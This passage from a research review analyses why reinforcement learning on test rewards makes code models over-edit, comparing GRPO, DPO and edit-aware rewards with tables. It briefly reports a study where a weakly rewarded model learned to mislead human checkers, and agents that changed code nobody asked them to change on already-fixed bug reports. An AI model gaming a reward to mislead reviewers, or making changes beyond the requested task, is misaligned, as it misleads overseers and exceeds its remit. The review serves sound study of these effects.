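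These explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions. Insurance should matter less when the model can see the tests, and rewriting should matter less when it already knows where the bug is. Drift should vary from one run to the next. The experiments here did not vary those conditions, so choosing between the explanations is still largely a matter of judgement. Only the lack of a penalty for larger changes follows from the reward itself. For artificial bugs, rewriting has somewhat better support than insurance.

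### Longer reasoning and longer programs

Reports that reinforcement learning makes models wordy usually measure the length of the whole answer, which in a reasoning model is mostly reasoning. *Elongation*, an entry in an online glossary for developers, gives the common explanation that a longer chain of thought offers a few more chances to reach the right answer, so length can grow even when only correctness is rewarded. This does not apply to the program itself, because a model can notice and correct a mistake later in its reasoning, but a mistaken line left in the program can make the tests fail.

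Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used GRPO with both kinds of reward and measured the length of the answers. For the test reward, they trained two reasoning models to write programs. For the preference reward, they trained two chat models, with reasoning switched off, on the scores of a reward model:

| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Evaluation | Mean tokens before and after training | Change |
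|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1.5 billion | LiveCodeBench | 12,665 → 11,830 | −7% |
| Test | 1.5 billion | MultiPL-E | 6,181 → 6,589 | +7% |
| Test | 7 billion | LiveCodeBench | 11,496 → 10,956 | −5% |
| Test | 7 billion | MultiPL-E | 4,121 → 4,794 | +16% |
| Preference | 4 billion | Arena-Hard | 1,139 → 2,374 | +108% |
| Preference | 4 billion | AlpacaEval | 737 → 1,993 | +170% |
| Preference | 8 billion | Arena-Hard | 1,171 → 2,343 | +100% |
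| Preference | 8 billion | AlpacaEval | 778 → 1,670 | +115% |

The preference reward at least doubled the length of answers, while the test reward slightly increased it in some cases and slightly decreased it in others. This supports the view that test rewards lack the length bias of preference rewards, but the comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed. The reasoning models already wrote very long answers, which left less room for growth. The counts also combine reasoning with code, so a program could double in length while barely changing a total of 11,000 tokens.

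Much of the answers' length was unnecessary even under the test reward. Li and colleagues multiplied the reward by 1/(1 + 0.33 × length/average length in the group), so an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A failing answer gets no reward, however short it is. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model used 2,127 tokens on MultiPL-E instead of 4,794, and its score was practically the same.

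Such a penalty would do little to reduce over-editing. The models in the repair experiments return the whole corrected program, so an answer that changes one line can be as long as one that changes ten. When the model also reasons at length, most of the tokens it could save are in the reasoning.

### Length effects in the loss

Some changes in length come from the loss, the formula that turns advantages into updates, rather than from the reward. GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers, so each token in effect receives the answer's advantage divided by the answer's length. In the example with six patches, each token would get 0.0071 in a passing answer of 100 tokens and 0.00071 in one of 1,000 tokens. In failing answers of the same lengths, each token would get −0.014 and −0.0014. Per token, the loss therefore reinforces correct answers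 more when they are short and penalises wrong answers less when they are long.

Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in 2025 and found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with and without GRPO's two divisions, by length and by standard deviation. When the divisions were included, answers kept growing after the reward had stopped improving much. Removing them made the growth level off and incorrect answers much shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

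Later work broadly agrees. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer answers than training on correct ones alone. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early stage of GRPO training with a later one on 100 school mathematics problems. Correct answers stayed at 212 tokens, and incorrect ones grew from 281 to 295. That increase is small and, with so few problems, could be due to chance.

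*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the length bias in GRPO as minor, because the effects of correct and incorrect answers roughly cancel. It reports a larger bias in GSPO, a variant that weights and limits updates by whole answers instead of single tokens. In practice, GSPO's limits discard more of the incorrect answers than of the correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominates and answers get shorter.

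A 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text was rewarded for correct answers under two different losses, with everything else held constant. Its answers became longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training set reversed the decline under GSPO. These experiments did not involve code, but they show that a trend in length during test-based training is not necessarily an effect of the test reward.

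The bias in the loss probably matters little for over-editing. Suppose a model reasons for 4,000 tokens and then writes a program of either 200 or 800 tokens. Each token in the 4,200-token answer carries only 14% more weight than one in the 4,800-token answer. The bias could matter more when answers are short and mostly code, as in Ke and colleagues' experiments. But edits grew in those experiments even though the runs averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch instead of within each answer, which removes the advantage for long failures.

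### The same reasoning length, different edits

Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the same leading models with and without reasoning, on bugs that both versions repaired, and found that reasoning did not consistently make edits larger. With an ordinary request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess edit distance for most models and slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7. Reasoning also made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. When the request also asked the models to preserve the original code, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made smaller edits with reasoning, and DeepSeek V3.2 made larger ones.

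Zhan and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter runs separate the two more cleanly because they started from the same model and used the same tasks. The edit-aware reward drove reasoning almost to the 4,096-token limit while cutting edits to 3.0 lines. The test reward also drove reasoning to the limit, but the model trained on it still edited 11.9 lines on average. The limit might have hidden a difference in how long the two models would have reasoned without it. But on a separate set of programs with a 16,384-token limit, they again came close to the maximum, averaging about 15,900 and 16,300 tokens.

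The content of the reasoning did differ. The model trained on tests alone argued that there must be a bug because the prompt said so about 0.6 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.04 for the other model. The other model used more tentative phrases, such as "might be", and tended to discuss whether a line was valid and worth keeping.

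## What happened to edits when models were trained on tests alone

At least three studies from 2026 trained models to repair code, using test results as the only reward, and then measured the repairs. All three used Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download and train. The models received a problem description and a broken program, and had to return the corrected program.

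| Study | Models (parameters) | Training programs | Test programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 and 7 billion | 10,242 in Python and 11,200 in Verilog, with bugs the model itself inserted | 164 in Python with bugs people inserted, 352 in Verilog with bugs models inserted |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 and 9 billion; Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 5,274 in Python with one-line bugs from *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 1,205 from the same source, based on different problems |
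| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 4,141 in Python with one to ten errors inserted by fixed rules | 400 in Python with one or two errors of other kinds |

### Edit size during training

Ke and colleagues tracked the edit cost, which is the number of lines a repair inserts, deletes or replaces, divided by the number of lines in the broken program. A repair that changes 12 lines of a 20-line program has an edit cost of 0.6. During training on tests alone, the pass rate and the edit cost both rose in Python and Verilog, and the edit cost eventually exceeded 0.6. Few of the bugs should need such a large change, because the instructions for inserting them were to make them subtle and keep the program's overall structure.

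Zhan and colleagues counted the lines their 4-billion-parameter model edited. Its average edit on the training programs grew from 3.94 lines to 8.28, although each bug occupied a single line and the prompt included an instruction to make minimal edits. Edit size and the pass rate rose and fell together for roughly the first 150 steps. The pass rate then began to level off, but the edits continued to grow in bursts. This later growth looks more like drift than a change needed to solve more tasks.

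A few complete rewrites can raise such an average considerably, and the average may include failed repairs. Results on new programs with known fixes are more informative.

### Fewer minimal fixes in Python and Verilog

Ke and colleagues count a repair as minimal if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the known fix. They ignore comments and formatting, and they drew 20 answers per program to estimate how often a single attempt succeeds. The last column below divides the rate of minimal fixes by the pass rate:

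| Language | Model size (parameters) | Pass rate before and after training | Rate of minimal fixes | Minimal fixes as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3 billion | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% | 63% → 43% |
| Python | 7 billion | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% | 70% → 53% |
| Verilog | 3 billion | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% | 74% → 39% |
| Verilog | 7 billion | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% | 64% → 12% |

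In three of the four rows, the rate of minimal fixes fell while the pass rate rose, so larger repairs must have replaced some of the small ones that the model used to make. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, gained 3.5 points in its Python pass rate but lost 13 points in minimal fixes. The exception is the smaller model's Python result, where the rate of minimal fixes did not fall. That model solved many more programs, and nearly all of the net gain came from larger repairs. This is weak evidence of over-editing, because the newly solved programs may have been harder to fix with small edits.

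Even for the smaller model in Python, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a program was a minimal fix fell from 61% to 42%, while the chance that at least one passed rose from 86% to 88%. Part of the fall is probably due to training, which tends to make a model's answers more alike. Still, the model stopped finding minimal fixes for some programs where it had sometimes found them before.

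The size of the excess matters too, because one extra changed line is less serious than a rewritten function. When repairs could change up to twice as many lines as the known fix, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell after training from 71% to 61% in Python and from 49% to 24% in Verilog. When Ke and colleagues repeated the Verilog comparison with tokens instead of lines, the rate of minimal fixes fell from 43% to 16%, but the rate of fixes within twice the minimum fell only from 50% to 38%. By tokens, over half of the trained model's passing repairs were therefore within twice the necessary size. Much of the excess was small changes to additional lines, not wholesale rewriting.

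To speed up generation, Ke and colleagues used a method that guesses the next few tokens by copying from the prompt and keeps the guesses that match the model's own output. The share of guessed tokens that matched is a rough measure of how much of the original program the models reused. After training, it fell from 50% to 26% in Verilog and from 58% to 48% in Python. This measure does not depend on whether a repair passes or on what counts as a minimal fix, and it too shows the larger change in Verilog. Because the trained model reused less, it was also about 35% slower at writing Verilog with this method.

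### Lower precision, but not always more lines

The results from Zhan and colleagues are less uniform. Edit precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed, fell at all three model sizes on new programs, but the average number of edited lines fell slightly for the two smaller models:

| Model size (parameters) | Pass rate | Edit precision | Recall (share of bugs fixed) | Average edited lines |
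|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 36.5% → 55.1% | 35.8% → 30.0% | 48.5% → 60.1% | 15.3 → 13.8 |
| 9 billion | 41.2% → 63.9% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 53.1% → 68.4% | 13.7 → 11.9 |
| 27 billion | 72.9% → 76.3% | 49.8% → 43.2% | 74.1% → 71.0% | 7.4 → 7.9 |

Precision and the average number of edited lines can fall together because a few very large edits dominate the average. Suppose a model repairs two programs that each need one changed line. Before training, it edits 1 line in the first program and 27 in the second, for an average of 14 lines and a precision of (100% + 4%)/2 = 52%. After training, it edits 3 lines and 21 lines. The average falls to 12 lines, but precision falls to (33% + 5%)/2 = 19% because the first repair now includes two unnecessary lines.

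Precision also gives no credit for edits that leave a bug unfixed, so a model that fixes more bugs should gain precision even if its edits stay the same size. The two smaller models fixed many more bugs but still lost precision. Dividing precision by recall roughly estimates the precision of the successful fixes alone (it would be exact if every program had one bug). This estimate fell from 74% to 50% for the smallest model, from 83% to 61% for the middle one and from 67% to 61% for the largest. Successful fixes thus seem to have become less precise in all three models, while the smaller models probably made fewer of the very large edits that raise the average.

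Another problem with the line counts is that, by the end of training, the smallest model averaged 8.28 edited lines on the training programs but 13.8 on the test programs, although both sets come from the same pool. Zhan and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two averages may treat failed or unfinished answers differently.

Some of the fall in precision may come from repairs that the scoring program missed, since it cannot always match a fix to a bug when the model has reorganized the surrounding code. A program that passes its tests should have no bugs left, so recall should be at least as high as the pass rate, but for the largest model after training it was about five points lower. Missed repairs would still suggest more restructuring, but they make the exact number of unnecessary lines uncertain.

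The smallest of these changes, the 9-billion-parameter model's loss of 2.2 points, could also easily be noise. In a separate comparison of reward settings, Zhan and colleagues report a second test-only result for the 4-billion-parameter model, with a precision of 33.4% instead of 30.0%. That difference of 3.4 points is larger than the 9-billion-parameter model's loss. It also means that the 4-billion-parameter model, the smallest, lost between two and six points, depending on which result one uses. The largest model's loss of 6.6 points is harder to dismiss as noise, though it too comes from a single run.

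When given correct programs, in which every edit is unnecessary, the same two smaller models both changed more of the programs after training. Among the programs it changed, the 4-billion-parameter model's average edit grew from 3.8 lines to 5.2, while the 9-billion-parameter model's shrank from 3.8 to 2.6. Averaged over all the correct programs, including those left alone, unnecessary edits rose from 2.6 lines to 4.2 for the 4-billion-parameter model and fell from 2.4 to 1.8 for the 9-billion-parameter model.

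The two models also differed on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what short programs do when they run. After training on tests alone, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 86% to 65%, while the larger model's rose from 89% to 92%. The smaller model's score fell even though it had become much better at writing programs that pass tests. This would be expected if it had learned to write new solutions instead of finding faults, but such a large drop might also come from unfinished or incorrectly formatted answers.

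### A test-only run without a baseline

Zhu and colleagues compared several reward designs, including one that trained a 4-billion-parameter model on correctness alone. That model repaired 73.5% of the test programs, with an excess edit distance of 0.189 and an added cognitive complexity of 0.677. They describe its edits as bulky, but their comparison does not include the model before this training, so it cannot show whether training made the edits larger.

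An appendix gives the untrained model's pass rate as 74.5%, its excess edit distance as 0.089 and its added complexity as 0.425. These figures come from a different test, in which every program had exactly one error. Other trained models had much lower excess edit distances on that test than on the main one, so the change of test may explain some or all of the apparent doubling in excess edit distance between the untrained model and the test-only run.

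A run on the main test gives a better indication of the untrained model's excess edit distance. Zhu and colleagues trained the same model with an edit-aware reward but let training adjust only a very small set of added weights, which limited how far the model's behaviour could change. After this training, its excess edit distance was 0.166 and its added complexity 0.676. Since the reward favoured smaller edits, the untrained model probably started at 0.166 or above. If so, the test-only run increased the excess only slightly, if at all. The test-only run is therefore good evidence that a test reward can leave large edits in place, but not that it enlarges them.

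### Other languages and real projects

Training the 7-billion-parameter model on Python also led it to make larger edits in Verilog, a language absent from the training. Ke and colleagues had the model repair Verilog to test whether it had adapted only to its training programs. Its rate of minimal fixes fell from 36% to 11%. Its pass rate fell by only eight points, so minimal fixes dropped from 64% of its passing repairs to 22%.

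Verilog repairs also became much less minimal when a model was trained only on Python, so familiarity with the kinds of problem in the test cannot fully explain the Verilog figures in the earlier table. The training and test programs for those figures came from the same collection, which might have made it easy for a trained model to write new solutions.

Zhan and colleagues evaluated their models on 484 harder tasks, with bugs that span several lines or are in larger projects. Training on tests alone changed edit precision by −2.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, +0.1 for the 9-billion and −9.0 for the 27-billion. Across these three sizes, the loss did not shrink steadily as models got larger.

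On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the largest model's edits became smaller relative to the developers' own. This benchmark is a collection of real issues from Python projects, which the model tackles as an agent. Zhan and colleagues compared the number of lines the model changed with the number in the developers' patch, counting only the issues it resolved. The model changed 62% more lines than the developers before training on tests alone, and 47% more afterwards. Where the developers changed 10 lines, that is a drop from about 16 lines to 15. The share of issues it resolved rose slightly, from 67.9% to 69.5%.

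Several things could explain the difference. The two versions of the model did not resolve exactly the same issues, a few large patches could shift the average, and a developer's patch is not necessarily the smallest one possible. The way the agent edits files may matter more. In the other repair tasks, a model has to write out the whole program anyway, so changing extra lines takes little additional work. An agent usually specifies the passage to replace, so each extra change takes more work. The study did not test this explanation, but the result is a good reason not to assume that over-editing in short repair tasks predicts the size of an agent's patches.

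### How much of the growth comes from the reward

Ke et al. and Zhan et al. also trained the same models on the same programs with edit-aware rewards, and the models' edits shrank instead of growing. This reversal is the best evidence that the reward matters, because it shows that the bugs, the models and the amount of training did not make growth inevitable.

The test reward may have allowed edits to grow without favouring larger ones. A run with random rewards would help to check this, because any growth in it would be drift, but none of the three studies includes one. Repeating the test-only runs would also help, since a real incentive should push most of them in the same direction. Ke and colleagues' models, in two sizes and two languages, all moved towards less minimal repairs, a more consistent result than drift alone would suggest.

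GRPO's length bias is another possible cause. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, lists it among the side effects of such training. But Ke and colleagues' comparison shows a change among correct repairs, and their edit-aware runs used the same algorithm with the same settings. The algorithm may affect how fast such a change spreads, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of this one.

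Ke and colleagues may have found a larger effect because they ran their experiments differently. Only Zhan and colleagues asked for small edits in the training prompt. They also gave five times as much weight to the penalty for departing from the starting model, which should slow any change in how the models edit. Their models reasoned at length before answering, while Ke and colleagues' models had at most 1,024 tokens for the whole answer. Because the studies differ in all these ways, one can't tell which difference led to the larger effect.

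Zhan and colleagues call test-only rewards the root cause of over-editing, a stronger claim than their results support. Before they trained it, their smallest model already edited 15 lines per program, and only 36% of its edits counted as necessary. Test-only training lowered that percentage by a few points, so most of the over-editing was there from the start. Alibaba had already trained these models after pretraining, possibly with test rewards, which may partly explain the starting level. The experiments cannot test this because they begin with the finished models.

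Older commercial models also show that large edits can have other causes. Ke and colleagues tested GPT-4, which OpenAI fine-tuned with human feedback. With an ordinary repair prompt, it fixed 70% of the Verilog programs but made a minimal fix in only 2%, a lower rate than the 7-billion-parameter model achieved after test-only training. OpenAI has not published the full details of GPT-4's training, so this result does not show that human feedback caused the large edits. However, it does make it doubtful that large edits require extensive training on tests.

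### Larger models and new programs

The largest model in these experiments has 27 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are probably much larger, and they also go through several kinds of training, often on long tasks in real projects. The results for the 27-billion-parameter model give no clear sign that the problem disappears with size. The model lost precision on both sets of repair tasks, but its patches for real issues became closer in size to the developers' patches. A larger model might find small fixes more easily, or it might be better at rewriting whole functions in ways that still pass the tests, so extrapolating from these models would be a guess.

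Another limit is that, except in SWE-bench Verified and some of the larger-project tasks, researchers or models inserted the bugs into correct programs. This made it unusually safe to leave the rest of the code unchanged. A developer fixing a real bug may have good reason to restructure the code around it. The experiments can show that a model changes more than an inserted bug requires, but not how often those extra changes would be wrong in ordinary maintenance.

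The results on edits are even weaker evidence about programs written from scratch. A model could make looser repairs without writing longer functions, especially if the repairs were loose because it wrote new solutions instead of fixing the existing code. Zhan and colleagues also tested their models on writing new programs, and training on tests alone raised the smallest model's pass rate from 42% to 50% on LiveCodeBench and from 43% to 44% on BigCodeBench. But they measured only whether the programs passed, not how long they were.

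*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports an earlier experiment on new programs, with a much weaker test reward. The model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each programming problem. Its programs became denser and more complex, and people who checked them were more likely to accept wrong ones. The reward made the code less readable, but dense code is a different fault from surplus code. Token limits may also have contributed. Answers were limited to 384 tokens, which favours compressed programs, and the same limit on prompts cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

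Given these limits, the best-supported conclusion is that passing tests does not by itself teach a model to make small repairs. Zhan and colleagues' test-trained models made many unnecessary changes to short programs that needed only a one-line fix, even when explicitly told to edit minimally. In small models, test rewards can also make repairs less minimal, as Ke and colleagues' Verilog results show most clearly. The experiments do not show that test rewards always enlarge edits, because two of Zhan and colleagues' models had lower line counts and the excess was smaller on real issues. They also provide no direct evidence that test rewards make new features longer than necessary, since none of them measured this.

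## Preference pairs and test rewards compared on the same repair tasks

Two of the three studies in the previous section also trained their models with DPO on ranked pairs of repairs. In both, this produced smaller edits than training on tests alone. That might suggest that preference training prevents code bloat, but a program ranked these pairs, not people or AI judges. (The third study, by Ke and colleagues, had no preference-trained model.)

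### Pairs ranked by tests and edit quality

Zhan and colleagues had each untrained model write 16 repairs for every training task. A repair earned one point for passing the tests, plus half its edit F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of edit precision and recall. They paired the best repair with the second worst, and the second best with the worst. This gave 7,501 pairs for the 4-billion-parameter model and 7,062 for the 9-billion-parameter model.

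Suppose the bug occupies one line. A passing repair that edits only that line scores 1.5. One that edits that line and nine others has a precision of 10% and an F1 score of 0.18, so it scores 1.09. A failing repair scores at most 0.5, so any passing repair ranks above it. The untrained models passed only about 40% of the time, so the lowest-scoring repairs for a task were usually failures. Most pairs therefore probably paired a precise, working repair with a broken one.

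For a supervised baseline, the researchers took the same samples, kept the two best passing repairs for each task and trained the model to reproduce them. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model first and the 9-billion one second:

| Training | Pass rate | Edit precision | Recall | Average edited lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5%, 41.2% | 35.8%, 43.9% | 48.5%, 53.1% | 15.3, 13.7 |
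| Supervised, on the model's own best repairs | 41.2%, 47.9% | 39.7%, 50.6% | 54.7%, 63.3% | 10.2, 7.2 |
| DPO | 51.5%, 56.6% | 40.5%, 52.1% | 61.2%, 68.6% | 8.7, 7.3 |
| GRPO on tests alone | 55.1%, 63.9% | 30.0%, 41.7% | 60.1%, 68.4% | 13.8, 11.9 |

DPO and the test reward led to almost the same recall, so the ten-point gap in precision comes from extra edits rather than missed bugs. The researchers ran each of these baselines only once, but precision varied by only about 1.5 points across three runs of their own edit-aware training, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The method that made smaller edits also had a lower pass rate, by 4 points for the smaller model and 7 for the larger.

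DPO's repairs were hardly more precise than the supervised baseline's, but their pass rate was 9 to 10 points higher. This fits how the pairs were made. Both methods learned from the most precise passing repairs, but DPO also learned from the rejected repairs, most of which had failed.

DPO may not have made successful fixes any tighter than before training. The previous section's rough estimate, precision divided by recall, is 74% for the smaller model before training, 66% after DPO and 50% after training on tests. For the larger model, the figures are 83%, 76% and 61%. The average edit probably shrank because the models made fewer very large edits, many of them in failed repairs.

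The smaller model left correct programs unchanged 31% of the time both before and after DPO, compared with 19% after training on tests. The larger model's rate rose from 37% to 41% after DPO and fell to 31% after training on tests.

### The label and the training method

In this comparison, DPO replaced GRPO, and the ranking took account of edit quality, which the test reward did not measure. A third set of runs helps to separate the effects of these two changes. Zhan and colleagues trained with GRPO on an edit-aware reward that, like the DPO ranking, gave the test result twice the weight of the F1 score. Precision reached 64.9% for the smaller model and 67.7% for the larger, and both models edited 3.0 lines on average.

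Adding edit quality to the GRPO reward raised precision by 35 points for the smaller model and 26 for the larger. Using GRPO instead of DPO raised precision by 24 and 16 points, with nearly the same information about each repair. Changing what the label measured had a larger effect than changing the training method, but both mattered. GRPO probably did better partly because it scores new attempts as the model improves. The DPO pairs all came from the untrained model, and few of them would have compared two working repairs.

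The comparison does not include DPO on pairs ranked by tests alone. If edits stayed small there too, DPO itself would be part of the reason.

### Pairs ranked by edit size alone

Zhu and colleagues sampled eight repairs of each training program and discarded those that failed. For DPO, they paired the remaining repair closest to the known fix with the one furthest from it, and marked the closest as preferred. Both repairs in a pair had passed, so the ranking contained no information about correctness. They also tried supervised training on the three closest repairs (rejection sampling) and on the known fixes.

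They tested the models on the kinds of error used in training and on 20 other kinds. As a check on general ability, they also measured the change in the models' scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which the untrained model scored 32.6%:

| Training | Pass rate, familiar errors | Pass rate, new errors | Excess edit distance, familiar errors | Excess edit distance, new errors | LiveCodeBench (points) |
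|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | 0.002 | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.100 | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.021 | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, edit-aware reward | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.046 | 0.050 | +0.6 |

On new errors, the run trained on tests alone had an excess edit distance of 0.189 and a pass rate of 73.5%. DPO halved the excess and repaired slightly more programs.

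Supervised training on the known fixes mostly taught the model to reverse the errors it had seen. Its edits on new errors were tiny, but that result covers only the 46% of programs that it repaired. DPO generalized much better, though its excess edit distance still rose from 0.021 on familiar errors to 0.092 on new ones. With the edit-aware reward, excess edit distance was nearly the same on familiar and new errors.

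Whether DPO or reinforcement learning performs better depends on the test. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one error in every program, DPO had the lower excess, 0.013 compared with 0.024. But it repaired only 64% of the programs, compared with 74.5% for the untrained model and 75% for reinforcement learning. When both repairs in a preference pair work, the pair trains the model to edit less but doesn't reward correctness, which may explain why DPO repaired fewer programs.

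Reinforcement learning had also sampled 16 repairs per program, compared with eight for DPO. When the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning run with eight, the excess on new errors was 0.030, so the extra samples do not explain its advantage in the main test. The label again mattered more than the training method. Adding edit size to the reward cut the excess from 0.189 to 0.050, whereas switching between DPO and reinforcement learning changed it less, and in opposite directions on the two tests.

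Training on a fixed set of repairs lowered LiveCodeBench scores. Scores fell most after training on the known fixes and less with the two methods that used the model's own samples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that supervised training overfits to narrow artificial data, while reinforcement learning better preserves skills that transfer. However, they give no LiveCodeBench score for the run on tests alone. Zhan and colleagues found that test-based training improved LiveCodeBench scores, but they did not report LiveCodeBench scores for DPO. It is therefore still unclear whether, with the same model and data, training on ranked pairs damages general ability more than training with a test reward.

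### A variant of DPO

DPO depends only on the gap between the two answers in a pair, so it can succeed while making both less likely. Suppose a model initially writes each of two repairs 10% of the time. If training lowers the better one to 5% and the worse one to 1%, the gap widens, but the model writes the better repair half as often. DPO-positive (DPOP) adds a penalty whenever the better answer becomes less likely than under the starting model. In this example, the penalty is proportional to ln(10/5), or 0.69.

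*Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DPOP in AdaPatcher, a repair system in which one model marks the lines that seem faulty and a second model rewrites the program. With CodeLlama 7B in both roles, the DPOP stage raised the share of lines preserved from 56.8% to 57.2% and barely changed the pass rate. The share rose more, to 62.2%, when GPT-4o replaced CodeLlama as the model marking faulty lines, although human checks found that GPT-4o located the bugs less accurately. GPT-4o more often marked no lines, which may have led the second model to change less.

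It is not entirely clear what those pairs measured. Dai and colleagues describe the worse repair in each pair as incorrect as well as larger, but *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026), which reused the data, describes both repairs as correct.

Zhu and colleagues tried DPOP on their own pairs, without the model that marks faulty lines. When training could change all the weights, DPOP reduced the excess on new errors to 0.064, compared with 0.092 for DPO, but the pass rate fell from 78.7% to 71.8%. When training adjusted only a limited set of added weights, the pass rate was 78.3% and the excess was 0.082. Reinforcement learning with the same restriction did better on both measures, with a pass rate of 79.7% and an excess of 0.051.

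### Learning small edits from examples

Supervised training can make edits smaller without any ranking or reward. In *PAFT* (2026), three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were tested on real Java bugs. Ordinary supervised training cut the average edit, measured in characters, by 20% to 47%, while pass rates changed by about a percentage point or less. So supervised training does not inevitably cause the collapse seen in Zhu and colleagues' supervised run.

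*PAFT* mainly proposes giving double weight during training to the parts of the correct program that also appear in the broken one. For the smallest model, this cut the average edit from 111 characters to 81 and raised the pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1%, compared with otherwise identical training. AdaPatcher's method, applied to the same model, gave an average edit of 112 characters and a pass rate of 5.9%.

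Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to shorten patches that other systems had written for real software issues. After supervised training alone, it produced much smaller patches but often broke them. The average number of issues resolved across four systems fell from 325 out of 500 to 276. The researchers then applied DPO, with the developer's patch as the better answer and a larger patch from the supervised model as the worse one. The average rose to 332, and the patches went from changing 15% more lines than the developers' patches to 4% more.

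Their explanation is that DPO taught the model to cut less after supervised training had made it cut too much. That fits poorly with the preference pairs, because the rejected patches were too large, not too small. More likely, the developers' patches worked and many of the rejected ones did not, so the model learned to write correct patches even though the pairs were selected by size.

When Zhan and colleagues adapted this approach to one-line bugs, adding DPO did not improve on supervised training. Their supervised models made small edits, averaging 2.9 and 2.7 lines, but passed only 38% and 48% of the tasks, about 16 percentage points below the models trained with test rewards.

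### The comparison with human preference

These experiments show that DPO can teach small edits when the ranking favours them. It would presumably teach long programs just as readily if the ranking favoured those. The experiments do not test the length bias of human preference, because the rankings did not come from human judgements.

A brief search found no experiment that trained the same model once on human or AI preferences and once on tests, and measured the size of its code each time. The survey *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) mentions a project that used an AI judge's feedback to align CodeLlama-7B with coding preferences, which would be half of such a comparison. Li and colleagues, whose results are described earlier, covered both kinds of reward, but they used different models for each and counted the tokens in whole answers.

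A fair test would train the same starting model on the same tasks with the same algorithm, once with each reward. It would also have to count code separately from explanation and include both repairs and new programs.

### Models trained on both signals

Comparing deployed models cannot separate the effects of preference and test rewards, because companies generally train each model on both. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's excess edit distance was about four times Claude Opus 4.7's. This difference could arise if OpenAI used a preference reward that favoured thorough answers, tests that rewarded extra precautions, example solutions with more input checks, or a combination of these.

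The order of training makes it even harder to tell which reward caused the bloat. If preference training leads a model to add input checks everywhere, later training on tests would do little to remove them, because the checks rarely make a test fail. The finished model would then over-edit because of preference training, even though its most recent training was on tests. Later preference training could also hide growth that a test reward had caused.

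A company could learn more by running the same repair tasks on versions of the model saved before and after each training stage. This would show when edits grew, although a stage's effect might depend on the order of the stages.

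## Training tasks that always call for a change

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that models edit too much because their training tasks nearly always call for a change. If so, a model could learn the habit under any reward.

Test-based training would reinforce this habit. When the original code fails its tests, an attempt that returns the code unchanged scores 0. With GRPO, that attempt gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt passes, so the model learns to return code unchanged less often.

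The usual methods of building training sets exclude tasks that need no change. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) collected more than 32,000 tasks from real projects in 20 programming languages for *SWE-rebench V2*. They ran each project's tests before and after the developers' change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. *FrogNano* (2026) applies the same rule to tasks that a language model writes. Filters for difficulty can have a similar effect. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) ran a 9-billion-parameter model four times on each task and dropped the tasks the model solved every time. Such a filter would usually drop a task that needed no change, since an agent that did nothing would pass.

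These rules make sense because a test that fails before the code is changed confirms that the task measures something, and a task that every attempt solves gives GRPO no signal. Companies' private training sets may differ.

### Bug reports about bugs already fixed

Gloaguen and colleagues built FixedBench, the set of 200 stale bug reports mentioned earlier, to test how agents behave when no change is needed. They drew the tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix to each project and recorded it as the latest entry in its history. They then gave the agent the original bug report. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, mostly in the model companies' own agent software. The agents made unnecessary changes to program code in 35% to 65% of the tasks.

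A blog post from the same research group, ETH SRI, gives a higher figure, up to 70%. That figure comes from more models and a different sample, with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from newer, less well-known projects. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in only 24% of those tasks, compared with 60.5% in the paper, so the rate depends heavily on the sample or the setup.

Most of the unnecessary edits seem to happen because the agent doesn't check whether the bug still exists. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each task. In 91% of the cases where Sonnet left the code alone, it had found that the bug was already fixed, compared with only 26% of the cases where it edited the code. It had also looked at the project's history in 64% of the cases where it left the code alone, but in only 31% of those where it made edits. In the 26% of edit cases where it had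 found the reported bug gone, it apparently changed the code anyway, often to fix a similar problem that nobody had reported. GPT-5.4's labels agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time.

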